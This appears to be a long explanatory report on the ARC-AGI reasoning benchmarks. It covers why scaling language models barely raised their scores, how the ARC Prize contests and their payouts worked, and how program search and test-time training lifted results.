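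AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, or 13.33%. That is about eight times icecuber's score on the semi-private set. The test's designers had tried to prevent brute-force solutions. AlexNot used 30 seconds of processor time per task, which cost $0.000035, so the whole set cost less than half a cent.

This result is level with the third-place entry in the 2025 contest, though Case and Danger place it level with the top three, which ARC Prize lists at 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. Those scores are for private tasks, on which AlexNot might do worse. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the neural network that had won in 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard, which does use hidden tasks. This suggests that the symbolic program solved some tasks that the network missed, though the leaderboard and the 2025 results may not cover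 exactly the same tasks.

By the end of the year, the winner of the 2026 contest had scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, far above both figures, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Case and Danger offer AlexNot as evidence that it is worth combining a neural network with a search that takes little compute and whose every step a person can read. They don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

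## Why did far larger language models barely improve?

GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2020. GPT-4o, a far more capable model in most other respects, solved about 5% of them in 2024. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Language models may only be able to reuse patterns they have already learned. They may lose track of shapes when they receive a grid as a line of text. They may also be unable to handle grids that large, or lack basic concepts such as inside and outside. Each explanation has some experimental support, and several of these problems probably combined to lower the scores.

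### How much the models grew

Chollet and colleagues write in the ARC-AGI-2 paper that base models grew by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024. On the ARC-AGI-2 website, they put the factor at 50,000 over five years. They don't explain in either place what the factor measures.

It is probably training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI used about 100 times as much with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. That makes a 10,000-fold increase over the two generations from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 used three times as much compute as GPT-4 Turbo, which would bring the increase since GPT-2 to around 30,000-fold.

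The 10,000-fold increase is in training compute, which depends on both the size of the network and the amount of text it learns from. Both grew, so the networks themselves became less than 10,000 times larger. The increase is also measured from GPT-2, released in 2019, whereas the scores begin with GPT-3. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute grew only about a hundredfold. The question is therefore why a hundredfold increase, or somewhat more, raised scores by only about five percentage points.

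GPT-4.5 scored 10.3% in ARC Prize's tests of March 2025, though it had two attempts at each task and GPT-4o had only one. The Decoder reports that Chollet compared this result with human scores above 95%. Even the average online worker, at 60%, scored far higher than GPT-4.5.

Scores didn't follow compute closely even among base models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% on the semi-private tasks in 2024 with a single attempt, according to *ARC Prize 2024*. That was almost three times GPT-4o's score and higher than GPT-4.5's a year later.

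### Retrieval without recombination

Chollet and Knoop think that base models can't put together a new rule. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. Given a prompt, the model retrieves the best-fitting program and applies it. To solve a new puzzle, it would have to combine several stored programs into a new one, which Chollet argues base models couldn't do.

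Suppose that cells in a puzzle fall towards whichever wall is red. A model may have stored one program for falling and another for picking out a colour, but it needs to combine them. More training data would add programs without helping the model to combine them, which would explain why making models larger made so little difference. *ARC Prize 2024* draws from this the very broad conclusion that the generality of leading AI systems was "roughly static" from 2020 to early 2024.

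The ARC Prize Foundation still held this view in 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest base models were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 as of that March. But it names no models and gives no scores, so "poorly" could mean 10% or 30%.

The best evidence for the retrieval explanation is that scores rose when systems did new work on each puzzle, even when those systems were much smaller. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) that solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks. It starts from random values and trains for about 20 minutes on only the puzzle it is solving. It uses no text or other puzzles, though its design includes some assumptions about grids. GPT-4o scored 9% on the same tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, reached 45%.

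Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 14 of 100 hidden tasks that were not on the internet, so it is too strong to say that base models can't solve anything new. Chollet could reply that those tasks resembled familiar patterns. That may be true, but without an independent measure of resemblance, he could say the same about any score. *ARC Prize 2024* also overstates the case when it says that no system predicting grids directly, without adaptation, had scored above 11%, since its own leaderboard includes Claude's 14%.

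Models also struggled even when told the rule. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) discusses an experiment in which Pu and Alford gave language models human-written instructions for the tasks. Scores improved notably, but many tasks remained unsolved. A model that fails even with the rule must have trouble with something else, such as reading the grid or writing out the answer.

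### Shapes lost in a line of text

A person sees the same bar of four red cells whether it is horizontal or vertical, but a language model usually receives the grid as digits, one row after another. A horizontal bar appears as 2222. If the bar is vertical and the grid is 20 cells wide, 19 other digits separate each 2 from the next.

Xu and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested whether this matters to GPT-4. They wrote three types of simple puzzle, in which the solver had to fill, move or pile up objects, and made a horizontal and a vertical version of each. The two versions were identical except for a quarter turn. They then repeated the test with a list of the objects in place of the raw grid. These are the numbers of puzzles that GPT-4 solved out of 50:

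| Puzzle type | Grid as text, horizontal | Grid as text, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

Rotating a puzzle 90 degrees doesn't make its rule harder, so GPT-4's drop from 46 to 1 must come from how the puzzle was presented. The object lists almost closed the gap between the two directions.

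The lists also helped on real tasks. Xu and colleagues chose 50 fairly easy ones from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, and GPT-4 solved 13 without the lists and 23 with them. It also explained 20 of the 23 correctly, compared with 3 of the 13.

But this result overstates how much the object lists help. They came from ARGA, the search program that turns a grid into a network of objects, and the 50 tasks were ones that ARGA could already solve. For each task, the researchers grouped the cells in the way ARGA had found best for solving it. Deciding which cells belong together is often a large part of the puzzle, so the lists gave GPT-4 some of the solution. On all 400 training tasks, the lists raised the number GPT-4 solved only from 81 to 97, or from 20% to 24%.

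Flattening also can't explain all of GPT-4's trouble with raw grids. Xu and colleagues made puzzles with just one row, where there is nothing to flatten. GPT-4 solved 33 of 50 when an object had to move by one cell, but only 12 of 50 when it had to move by three. When given lists of objects instead of raw grids, it solved 50 and 49, respectively. GPT-4 seems to have had difficulty picking out objects and counting cells even along a single line.

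Showing the model pictures of the puzzles didn't solve the problem. When Xu and colleagues gave images of the 50 tasks to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, it solved only two. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest a possible reason. Images preserve the layout, but a vision model cuts them into fixed-size patches, and cells that don't line up with the patches may blur together.

Newer models did better when they used both images and text. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), combining the two raised GPT-4o's score on the 400 public evaluation tasks from 8.25% to 14.5%, and raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, from 35% to 42.25%. Part of the gain came from having the models correct themselves after switching formats. Without that step, GPT-4o scored 13.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.75%.

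### A network that treats the grids as pictures

In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) tackled the puzzles without using language. They trained a small vision network, with 18 million parameters, from scratch on only the 400 training tasks and extra examples of those tasks. It scored 54.5% on the public evaluation set, compared with 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best direct prompting result of 2024. Combining the network with a second type of vision network raised the score to 60.4%, level with the average online worker.

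The network treats each puzzle as a task of turning one image into another. Hu and colleagues enlarge each grid by a random amount and place it at a random position on a larger canvas. This teaches the network that a shape stays the same when it moves or changes size. The network reads the canvas in 2-by-2 patches and predicts a colour for every position in the output.

The researchers removed these visual features one by one to see how much they contributed. The score fell by 27.7 points, to about 27%. The random enlargement alone accounted for 6.2 points.

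This is good evidence that visual features help, but it doesn't show that vision was what language models lacked. Hu and colleagues' network trains on each new puzzle for about 70 seconds before answering. The version without the visual features did the same, and it still scored about three times as high as GPT-4o. In another test, the researchers kept most of the visual features but numbered the patches in a single line, much like words in a text, and the score dropped only from 54.5% to 51%. The drop would probably have been larger if flattening the grid were the main obstacle, although each patch still held a small square of it.

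An ordinary vision network can also fail badly. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2024) trained a standard one on a million examples of each public training task, one task at a time, and it still scored close to 0% on many of the tasks. The network was small, with three layers, but it was given far more examples of each rule than any solver gets in the real test.

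### Grid size and the length of the answer

Mikel Bober-Irizar thinks the size of the grids matters more for language models than the difficulty of the rules. He argued this in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, which he wrote as anokas in December 2024, a few days after OpenAI announced o3. He sorted the tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. Even models before o3 did very well on the smallest tasks, but they struggled above roughly 512 cells. For o3, the limit was perhaps 4,096.

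Using LeGris and colleagues' data on online workers, Bober-Irizar found that people's success didn't depend on grid size, which suggests that larger puzzles don't simply have harder rules. The models' better results on small grids are also a problem for the retrieval explanation. If base models couldn't form new rules, they should have failed on small grids too, unless the small public tasks were unusually familiar to them.

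He then ran a direct test with o1-mini, a small reasoning model. He took 39 tasks that it had solved and doubled every row and column, so that each cell became a 2 by 2 block. The model solved only 8 of the 39 enlarged versions, or 21%. Some failures would be normal on any second try, because the model's answers vary. But Bober-Irizar had earlier rerun 57 tasks that o1-mini had solved for ARC Prize, and it solved 39 of them again, or 68%. The fall to 21% is much too large to be explained by that variation.

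He ran the test on only one model, which was not a base model, and he didn't give the enlarged tasks to people. Doubling can also change a rule slightly, since "move one cell" becomes "move two cells".

Long answers are also hard to get right because a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. Suppose a model gets each cell right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It would get a 10 by 10 grid entirely right 37% of the time and a 20 by 20 grid only 2% of the time. At 99.9% per cell, these figures rise to 90% and 67%. A model's accuracy per cell could therefore improve for years with little effect on its score, and then the score could rise suddenly.

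Bober-Irizar makes a similar argument about grid size. The demonstration grids in most tasks total around 1,000 cells, so a model's score stays low until it can handle that many, and then jumps. He concludes that the test may have understated how well earlier models could reason and overstated how much o3 improved on them.

Slips in writing the answer probably weren't the main cause of failure, though. In LeGris and colleagues' comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers were usually the right size but had about a fifth of their cells wrong, which looks more like misunderstanding the puzzle than mistyping the answer. But misreading a large input grid could also produce answers like these.

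A size limit may not fully excuse the models. Bober-Irizar heard someone at a conference compare giving these puzzles to a language model with asking people to reason in four dimensions. He finds the comparison reasonable, but adds that a truly general AI should be able to handle such problems.

### Missing concepts

Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell considered a more basic possibility, that solvers lack the concepts the puzzles rely on. Solving one puzzle about inside and outside is weak evidence that a solver understands the idea, because a solver that understands it should be able to apply it in many different settings. So for ConceptARC, released in 2023, they wrote several puzzles by hand for each of 16 concepts.

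GPT-4 did much worse on ConceptARC than either people or the best program from the 2020 contest, as Xu and colleagues note. A model can learn from text how people use the word "inside" without being able to tell which cells of a grid are inside a shape. This would fit with the slow progress, since more text mainly teaches a model more about how people use words.

But Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell gave GPT-4 the grids as text, much as Xu and colleagues did before switching to object lists. A model that can't find the shape in a string of digits will fail puzzles about "inside" even if it has the concept. Xu and colleagues expected object lists to raise GPT-4's ConceptARC score as well.

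Their own one-row puzzles partly support that. With object lists, GPT-4 solved all 50 puzzles that required it to remove stray cells and 40 of 50 that required it to recolour objects by size. It must have had some grasp of noise and size to work these rules out from examples. It did less well when an object had to move until it touched another, solving 37 of 50. On the 50 real tasks, adding information about how the objects were related cut its score from 23 to 16. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail overwhelmed the model. It may also have been poor at reasoning about relations, which many of the puzzles require.

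Training on other puzzles helps a model solve new ones. Hu and colleagues' vision network scored 26.4% when it trained only on the puzzle it was solving, about half its score when it first trained on the 400 public tasks.

### Telling errors of seeing from errors of reasoning

Recent studies have tried to measure how many failures come from each source. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) compared a one-stage procedure, in which models took in and solved a puzzle in a single step, with a two-stage procedure that separated perception from reasoning. The two-stage procedure raised scores, mostly by reducing perception errors. The researchers also reviewed the models' reasoning by hand and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception errors.

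That figure may not apply to ARC-AGI-1. The study used three other sets of visual puzzles, including Mini-ARC, whose grids measure only 5 by 5. Its models also worked from images, while most of the scores from 2020 to 2024 came from models that read text. And a model's written reasoning does not always reliably show why it failed.

The balance between the two kinds of error also differs from model to model. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) describes a method in which a stronger model helps a weaker one with either seeing or reasoning, and counts how many of the weaker model's errors disappear. On the same set of problems, some models benefited more from help with seeing and others from help with reasoning. So even if GPT-4 mostly failed to see the shapes, a later model may have failed for a different reason.

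### What each explanation predicts

Flattening and grid size are closely related, because wider rows push vertical neighbours further apart in the text. Both are compatible with the retrieval explanation, since a model might misread many of the puzzles and also be unable to combine patterns in the ones it reads correctly. Missing concepts could add to either problem. The disagreement is mostly over how much each one matters, and the explanations lead to different predictions about that.

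A better format alone improved base models only slightly, by four percentage points for GPT-4 with object lists and about five for GPT-4o with images. If flattening had been the main problem, the gains should have been much larger.

If long grids were the problem, letting the model write a short program that draws the answer should help. Greenblatt's method did this and raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%. But it also generated thousands of programs per task and tested them on the demonstrations, which is the kind of new work Chollet says base models need.

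If models lacked concepts, training them on many more puzzles should raise their scores, even without extra work on each new puzzle. If the retrieval explanation is right, that training should help much less than adapting the model to each new puzzle, and adapting it should work even when the grids are still given as lines of text.

The largest gains came from adapting the model to each puzzle. The winners of the 2024 contest further trained a language model of 8 billion parameters on each puzzle's demonstrations and scored 53.5% on the private tasks. This fits the retrieval explanation best. However, *ARC Prize 2024* reports that such training depended heavily on extra ARC-like puzzles and altered copies of the demonstrations, which could also have taught the model to read grids and supplied some of the missing concepts.

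## What did the million-dollar prize change?

Chollet and Knoop launched ARC Prize on 11 June 2024, offering more than $1 million in prizes. Over the next five months, the record on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks rose by more than 20 percentage points, after rising about 14 in the previous four years. If the prize caused that jump, progress may have been slow before partly because few people were working on the puzzles. But language models and the contest's computers also improved in 2024, and both could have raised scores without a prize.

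### The terms of the contest

Knoop had co-founded Zapier, which makes automation software. In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, Greg Kamradt recalls Knoop telling him in early 2024, "We gotta blow this up." Kamradt, who later helped run the contest, had to ask what ARC was. Mitchell (2024) writes in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that most people in AI barely knew of the puzzles before the prize.

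Most of the money depended on a score that nobody was close to. By autumn 2024 ARC Prize listed a Grand Prize of $600,000 (Mitchell's essay gives $500,000) and $125,000 in progress prizes, which the organisers would pay whatever the scores were. The team with the best score was guaranteed only $25,000. The rest of the money was for events, improvements to the test and a separate leaderboard for commercial models.

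To win the Grand Prize, a team had to solve 85% of the private tasks. In an update the day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) called this target "somewhat arbitrary" and said the organisers had considered 95% to 100%. At launch they had presented 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation set. They withdrew this claim after a reader pointed out that researchers had tested people only on the easier training tasks. The average online worker scores about 60% on the evaluation tasks, far below the target.

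Each entry could run on one graphics processor for up to 12 hours, or about seven minutes per task. The organisers limited computing power mainly because Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency, and a brute-force search might win with unlimited computing. They also had to stay within Kaggle's cost limits. Entries had no internet access, which made cheating harder but also ruled out GPT-4 and other commercial models.

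To collect any money, a team had to publish its code and methods for anyone to use. Knoop wanted this rule to counterbalance the secrecy of the leading AI companies. If someone passed 85% in private, the organisers planned to keep the prize open until somebody reproduced the result in public.

### Turnout and winning scores

| Contest | Money on offer | Teams | Entries | Papers | Best prize-winning score |
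|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20,000 | 913 | – | – | About 20% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| ARCathons, 2022 and 2023 | – | – | – | – | Record of 33% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2023 |
| 2024 | Over $1 million | 1,430 | 17,789 | 47 | 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| 2025 | $1 million | 1,455 | 15,154 | 90 | 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| 2026 | $2 million | 8,466 | 98,208 | 708 | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 |

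The counts for 2024 and 2025 come from ARC Prize, and those for 2026 from Faisal. Faisal dates the 90 papers to 2024, but ARC Prize (2025) counted 47 papers in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The 2026 team count covers two Kaggle contests, one for each version of the test, and may count a team twice if it entered both.

The last column mixes three different tests, so it doesn't show a single line of progress. The scores up to 2024 are for the same 100 private tasks, so they are comparable apart from changes in computing and the number of attempts, and possible tuning. The drop to 24.03% in 2025 reflects harder puzzles. For example, the ARChitects team won in 2024 with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, then came second in 2025 with 16.53% on ARC-AGI-2, even though ARC Prize describes its 2025 system as much better than its old one.

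The rise from 24.03% to 91.25% is real progress, since both scores are for private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 belongs to neither series. ARC-AGI-3 also scores how few moves a player needs, so 72.56% isn't the share of environments the program finished.

### Who won in 2026, and what they were paid

Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest and came second on ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs, a company, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest and came second on ARC-AGI-2. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the paper contest for a method that lets a model search a full record of what it has seen and done. Faisal reports that the organisers awarded nearly $1 million in all, including about $450,000 to Chen. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

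According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. By then, the Grand Prize had become a $275,000 award for the best written account of a solution, which judges would score on six criteria, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Reaching 85% earned a separate $150,000 bonus.

The published rules reserved that bonus for the first eligible solution, but Faisal reports that all four teams shared it. The organisers may have changed the terms during the year. An equal share would be $37,500. Together with the Grand Prize and the $75,000 for first place, that makes $387,500, so Chen's total is plausible if the rest came from ARC-AGI-3 and the paper contest.

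Those sums are much larger than those in earlier years. The lists of winners for 2024 and 2025 each add up to $137,500, with $50,000 for the top scores and $87,500 for papers. (The organisers' own total for 2024, $125,000, seems to omit five runners-up in the paper contest.) The first two contests of the million-dollar prize therefore paid out about $275,000 in total.

### The best score of 2024 won nothing

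A team called MindsAI had the highest score in the 2024 contest, 55.5%, but it chose not to publish its code and so couldn't claim a prize. The $25,000 for first place went to the ARChitects, who had scored two percentage points less.

When it announced the winners, ARC Prize (2024) conceded that the publication rule was a poor fit for well-funded start-ups. A company that hopes to build a business on its method has little reason to publish it for $25,000. MindsAI might have published for the $600,000 Grand Prize, but its score was almost 30 points too low. The organisers had reserved most of the money for reaching that target, so they had little to offer for the best method of the year.

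The 2024 rules also let a team see its final score before deciding whether to publish. For 2025, ARC Prize required teams to release their code before they received their official private scores. The live leaderboard switched to the semi-private tasks, and the organisers scored each final entry only once on the private ones. This made it harder to tune a program to the private set over many submissions. MindsAI entered again, came third with 12.64%, and published its solution.

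### Did the prize cause the jump in 2024?

The timing of the gains suggests that the prize helped, but some came too soon for it to be the likely cause. The best score on launch day was 18%, among 30 teams. ARC Prize announced a record of 39% on 21 June, ten days after the launch, and MindsAI had passed 40% by 19 July. A team could submit and adjust an existing system in ten days, but could hardly invent one that beat four years of earlier work.

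The leading team had been at work well before the prize. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI had taken part in the ARCathons, and their team shared first place in 2023 using an early form of the approach that succeeded in 2024. The prize may have led them to work harder or longer, but it can't have given them the idea.

Better hardware may explain some of the early gain too. Entrants in the previous contest had five hours on a weaker processor, and the program that set the 34% record used all of that time, so the organisers doubled the computing for 2024. A program that had run out of time could have scored higher with the same method. The later rise from 39% to 55.5%, which took the rest of the contest, is harder to explain by preparation or hardware.

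Another reason for doubt is that people who couldn't win any money did about as well. A separate leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, allowed commercial models and about 1,000 times as much computing as the paid contest, but offered no prizes in 2024. Jeremy Berman topped it with 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, almost the same as the winning score in the paid contest. ARC Prize found it surprising that scores on the two had kept pace with each other.

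This is some evidence that the money wasn't essential, though the unpaid leaderboard is a poor control group. The same organisers ran it, and it got the same publicity. Its entrants also had stronger models than anyone could run offline, which may have made up for weaker incentives. The comparison can't rule out that attention mattered and the cash was mostly a way of getting it. At the launch, critics complained that $1 million was tiny next to the value of AGI. Knoop, who had put up $1 million himself, argued that a small sum could have a large effect by making more researchers aware of the problem.

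The turnout figures only partly support that reading. The 2024 contest offered at least 50 times as much money as the 2020 one and ran for longer, yet it attracted only 57% more teams. From 2024 to 2025, the number of teams barely changed and the number of entries fell by 15%, even though the organisers had raised the Grand Prize to $700,000 and the puzzles were much better known. The harder test may have put people off, but a larger prize still doesn't seem to bring in many more contestants.

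Turnout did rise almost sixfold in 2026. The guaranteed prizes for top scores on ARC-AGI-2 had gone up from $50,000 to $275,000, which may be a better incentive than a jackpot nobody expects to win. But there was also a second contest with a new kind of puzzle, and AI tools had made entries easier to write. Case and Danger, for example, acknowledge help from Claude models with their code and research. With so many changes in one year, it's hard to tell how much each contributed to the rise.

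### Papers and shared code

The number of papers submitted to the contest also grew, from 47 to 90 to 708. The contest paid up to $50,000 for the best one, however, and because the count covers only submissions, it would start from zero in 2024 regardless of what researchers had been writing before. A fairer measure would be all published work on the puzzles, including papers whose authors never entered.

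The case for the prize is much stronger for shared code, because one team's influence on another is easy to trace. NVARC, the 2025 winner, combined an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 method with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, which won that year's top paper award. NVIDIA identifies the team as two of its researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. Puget had been a runner-up in the 2024 paper contest. In 2026, Case and Danger combined NVARC's neural network with AlexNot.

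Without the publication rule, the ARChitects might have kept their method private, as MindsAI did. Some of this sharing would have happened anyway, since researchers often publish without being paid, but the prize required every winner to publish, including a team from a large company. In 2026 ARC Prize also added two milestone prizes for the best open solutions to ARC-AGI-3 partway through the contest, which gave other teams time to build on those solutions.

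The contest also produced cheap systems. The winning 2025 entry cost $0.20 per task, according to Chollet and colleagues. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had tested at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task. A system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30 per task. The contest entry was much less accurate than either, but anyone could download it and run it offline.

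### The AI companies outside the contest

In December 2024 the organisers also claimed that the prize had helped to cause a "massive vibe shift" away from simply making language models larger. Their examples were AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems, and OpenAI's o1. DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024, one month after the prize was launched, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September, three months after the launch. Systems like these take longer than that to develop, so both companies must have chosen their direction before the prize existed, which counts against the organisers' claim.

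The largest jump on ARC-AGI-1 also came from outside the contest. On 6 December 2024 the organisers argued that five months of unsuccessful attempts were strong evidence that no solution yet existed. Two weeks later they announced the results of OpenAI's o3, which were far above anything in the contest. OpenAI could not have won the prize with o3, because it wasn't going to publish the model or run it offline on Kaggle.

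On ARC-AGI-2, contestants also reproduced openly and cheaply what companies had already shown to be possible. When the 2026 contest opened in March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both older tests as effectively saturated, but the best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 was still the 24.03% from the previous autumn. Contestants didn't pass 85% until later in the year.

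Companies started paying attention to the test. By December 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all reported ARC-AGI scores in the documents they publish with new models. ARC Prize (2025) counted at least eight efforts to solve the puzzles by organisations with more than $1 million in funding, including one by Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 contest two years later. The organisers say that several start-ups changed their plans to work on the test.

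The prize's effect on the test's fame is hard to separate from o3's. Knoop and Chollet wrote in January 2025 that nearly everyone in tech had heard of the test "after our OpenAI o3 testing", which suggests that most of its fame came from a result outside the contest. But the prize may have been why OpenAI chose these puzzles to demonstrate o3, since few people would have recognised them six months earlier. If so, the prize was partly responsible for how the world measured reasoning models, though that doesn't mean it helped create them.

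### What would settle the question

Rerunning old programs could test some of the rival explanations. Running the best 2023 entry on the 2024 hardware would show how many points the extra computing power added. Replacing the language model in the ARChitects' 2024 system with one from early 2023 would show how many points came from better models. The rest of the 20-point rise would be due to new methods.

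That still wouldn't show whether people developed those methods because of the prize. Comparing ARC-AGI-1 with a similar test that had no prize, such as ConceptARC, probably wouldn't settle it either. The prize would look important if ConceptARC scores had stayed flat while ARC-AGI-1 scores rose. But a method that works on one set of coloured grids will often work on another, so scores on both would probably have risen even if the prize had caused all the progress.

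A cleaner experiment would use unsolved tests that need different methods and have had similar amounts of attention. A funder would offer prizes for a randomly chosen half and publicise all of them equally. After two years, researchers could compare the scores, the number of people working on each test and the amount of code they had released. Adding a third group with neither money nor publicity would separate the effects of the two, which isn't possible from the history of ARC Prize alone.

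## How did systems that adapt to each puzzle raise the scores?

The systems that ended the plateau on ARC-AGI-1 did a lot of new work on each puzzle before answering it, which Chollet and colleagues call test-time adaptation. Some had a language model write thousands of short programs and tested them on the puzzle's demonstrations. Others trained a neural network further on the demonstrations. Both methods got good scores from models that did badly when they answered directly, which suggests that those models had lacked a way to adapt to each puzzle.

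### Thousands of programs per puzzle

GPT-4o solved about 5% of the semi-private tasks when it wrote out the answer grid directly. In June 2024, Greenblatt had the same model write about 8,000 Python programs for each task (*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, 2024). His software ran every program on the demonstration inputs, kept the ones that produced all the correct outputs, and used them to produce the test output.

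Icecuber, the 2020 winner, had also searched for programs, but only by chaining hand-written operations. GPT-4o had learned from a lot of human code, and its prompt contained the demonstrations, so its guesses were much closer to the right rule, and a few thousand were often enough.

The prompt was about 30,000 tokens long. It gave each grid both as a picture and as text, with coordinates for every cell and a list of the cells in each connected shape. When the output was the same size as the input, the prompt also listed the cells that had changed. It included a few worked examples, which Greenblatt wrote by hand, to show how to reason about a puzzle before writing code.

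From about 5,000 programs, the software picked the 12 whose outputs were closest to the correct ones. It then showed GPT-4o what each program had produced and prompted it for corrected versions, about 3,000 in all. Finally, it submitted the three test outputs that the successful programs produced most often.

Greenblatt reported these scores on 100 tasks from the public evaluation set:

| Version | Programs per task | Score |
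|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts pooled | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts pooled, plus revision | About 8,160 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, so ten times as many programs would add only about ten points. Revision was a much better use of the model. It fixed about a fifth of the tasks the system was still getting wrong, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs from the best prompt. GPT-4o often made small mistakes, such as placing a shape one cell too far along, which are easy to correct once the wrong output is visible.

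On 100 easier tasks from the training set, the full system scored 72% with three attempts per task. With two attempts, it scored 70% on the training tasks and 48% on the evaluation tasks. These samples are small, so the scores have a standard error of about five points. The method later scored 43% on the semi-private set, which is a more reliable figure. ARC Prize notes that this version wrote only 2,048 programs per task.

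Greenblatt at first presented his result as a record. Readers pointed out that the previous record holder had scored 52% on the public evaluation set but only 34% on the private tasks, and Greenblatt agreed that he wouldn't have made the claim if he had known. His own method turned out to do equally well on public and semi-private tasks, which also makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was remembering public puzzles from its training data.

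### Whether this counts as learning

Chollet had said that language models don't learn anything while they answer. Greenblatt thought his own result contradicted this. He argued that solving half of the tasks surely takes some learning about each one, and that picking the best of 6,000 programs couldn't account for all of it, since this would have achieved nothing if GPT-4o had written random Python. He concluded that the model must have learned something from the demonstrations in its prompt.

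Chollet's answer, quoted by a reader under the post, was that writing and checking programs is program synthesis. A language model provides intuition about where to look, and running the code adds the exactness the model lacks.

The two accounts of how the system works are nearly the same, but they differ over how much credit to give the model. Greenblatt accepted that a solver that needs thousands of tries and an outside check has learned the rule only weakly. He also attributed some of the failures to GPT-4o's poor vision, since it couldn't read the colours in pictures of grids larger than 12 by 12.

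### Evolving programs, and then instructions

Later systems repeated the revision step many times. Jeremy Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes one that built on Greenblatt's work. Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write candidate programs, ranked them by how well they did on the demonstrations, and had the model write new ones based on the best. The system scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, ten points more than Greenblatt's method, though the stronger model may account for part of the gain.

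The approach worked less well on ARC-AGI-2. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman explains that many of the newer rules require long, fragile code in Python. He kept the evolutionary search but had the model write instructions in plain English, which can express rules that are awkward to program. A second model then applied the instructions to the demonstrations. The drawback is that a model may follow a correct instruction badly, whereas Python code gives the same result every time.

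Other researchers continued to search for programs but tried to make the search improve with experience. Chollet and colleagues describe a system by Eric Pang that builds a library of useful pieces of code as it works. Another system, SOAR, trains its language model on the model's own search attempts, and ARC Prize reports that it solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

### Test-time training, step by step

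The second method changes the network itself. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, normally stay fixed once its developers have finished training it. Test-time training updates them for each puzzle, using the demonstrations as training data. Three demonstrations are far too few for ordinary training, so most of the technique consists of getting more out of them. The falling-cells puzzle from the first section shows how:

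1. Hide one demonstration. Pairs 1 and 2 become the examples, and pair 3 becomes a practice question with a known answer. Hiding each pair in turn gives three practice tasks.
2. Multiply the practice tasks. A grid can be turned and mirrored in eight ways, counting the original, and its colours can be swapped. If every grid in the puzzle makes a quarter turn clockwise, the cells fall to the left instead of down, but they do so in every pair, so the puzzle still has one consistent rule. With 16 colour schemes, three practice tasks become 384.
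3. Train briefly. The network practises predicting the hidden outputs. To save time and memory, developers often train only an added set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, and start again with a fresh one for the next puzzle.
4. Answer from several views. The network solves turned, mirrored and recoloured versions of the real test input, and the software converts each answer back to the original orientation and colours.
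5. Vote. The answers that come up most often become the two attempts.

None of this uses the answer to the real test. The network gets the same demonstrations as a person does.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) credits Akyürek and colleagues (2024) with showing that training on these hidden-pair tasks improves a language model's accuracy on the puzzles. The ARChitects, who won first prize in 2024 with a score of 53.5% on the private tasks, combined test-time training with a better way of choosing answers.

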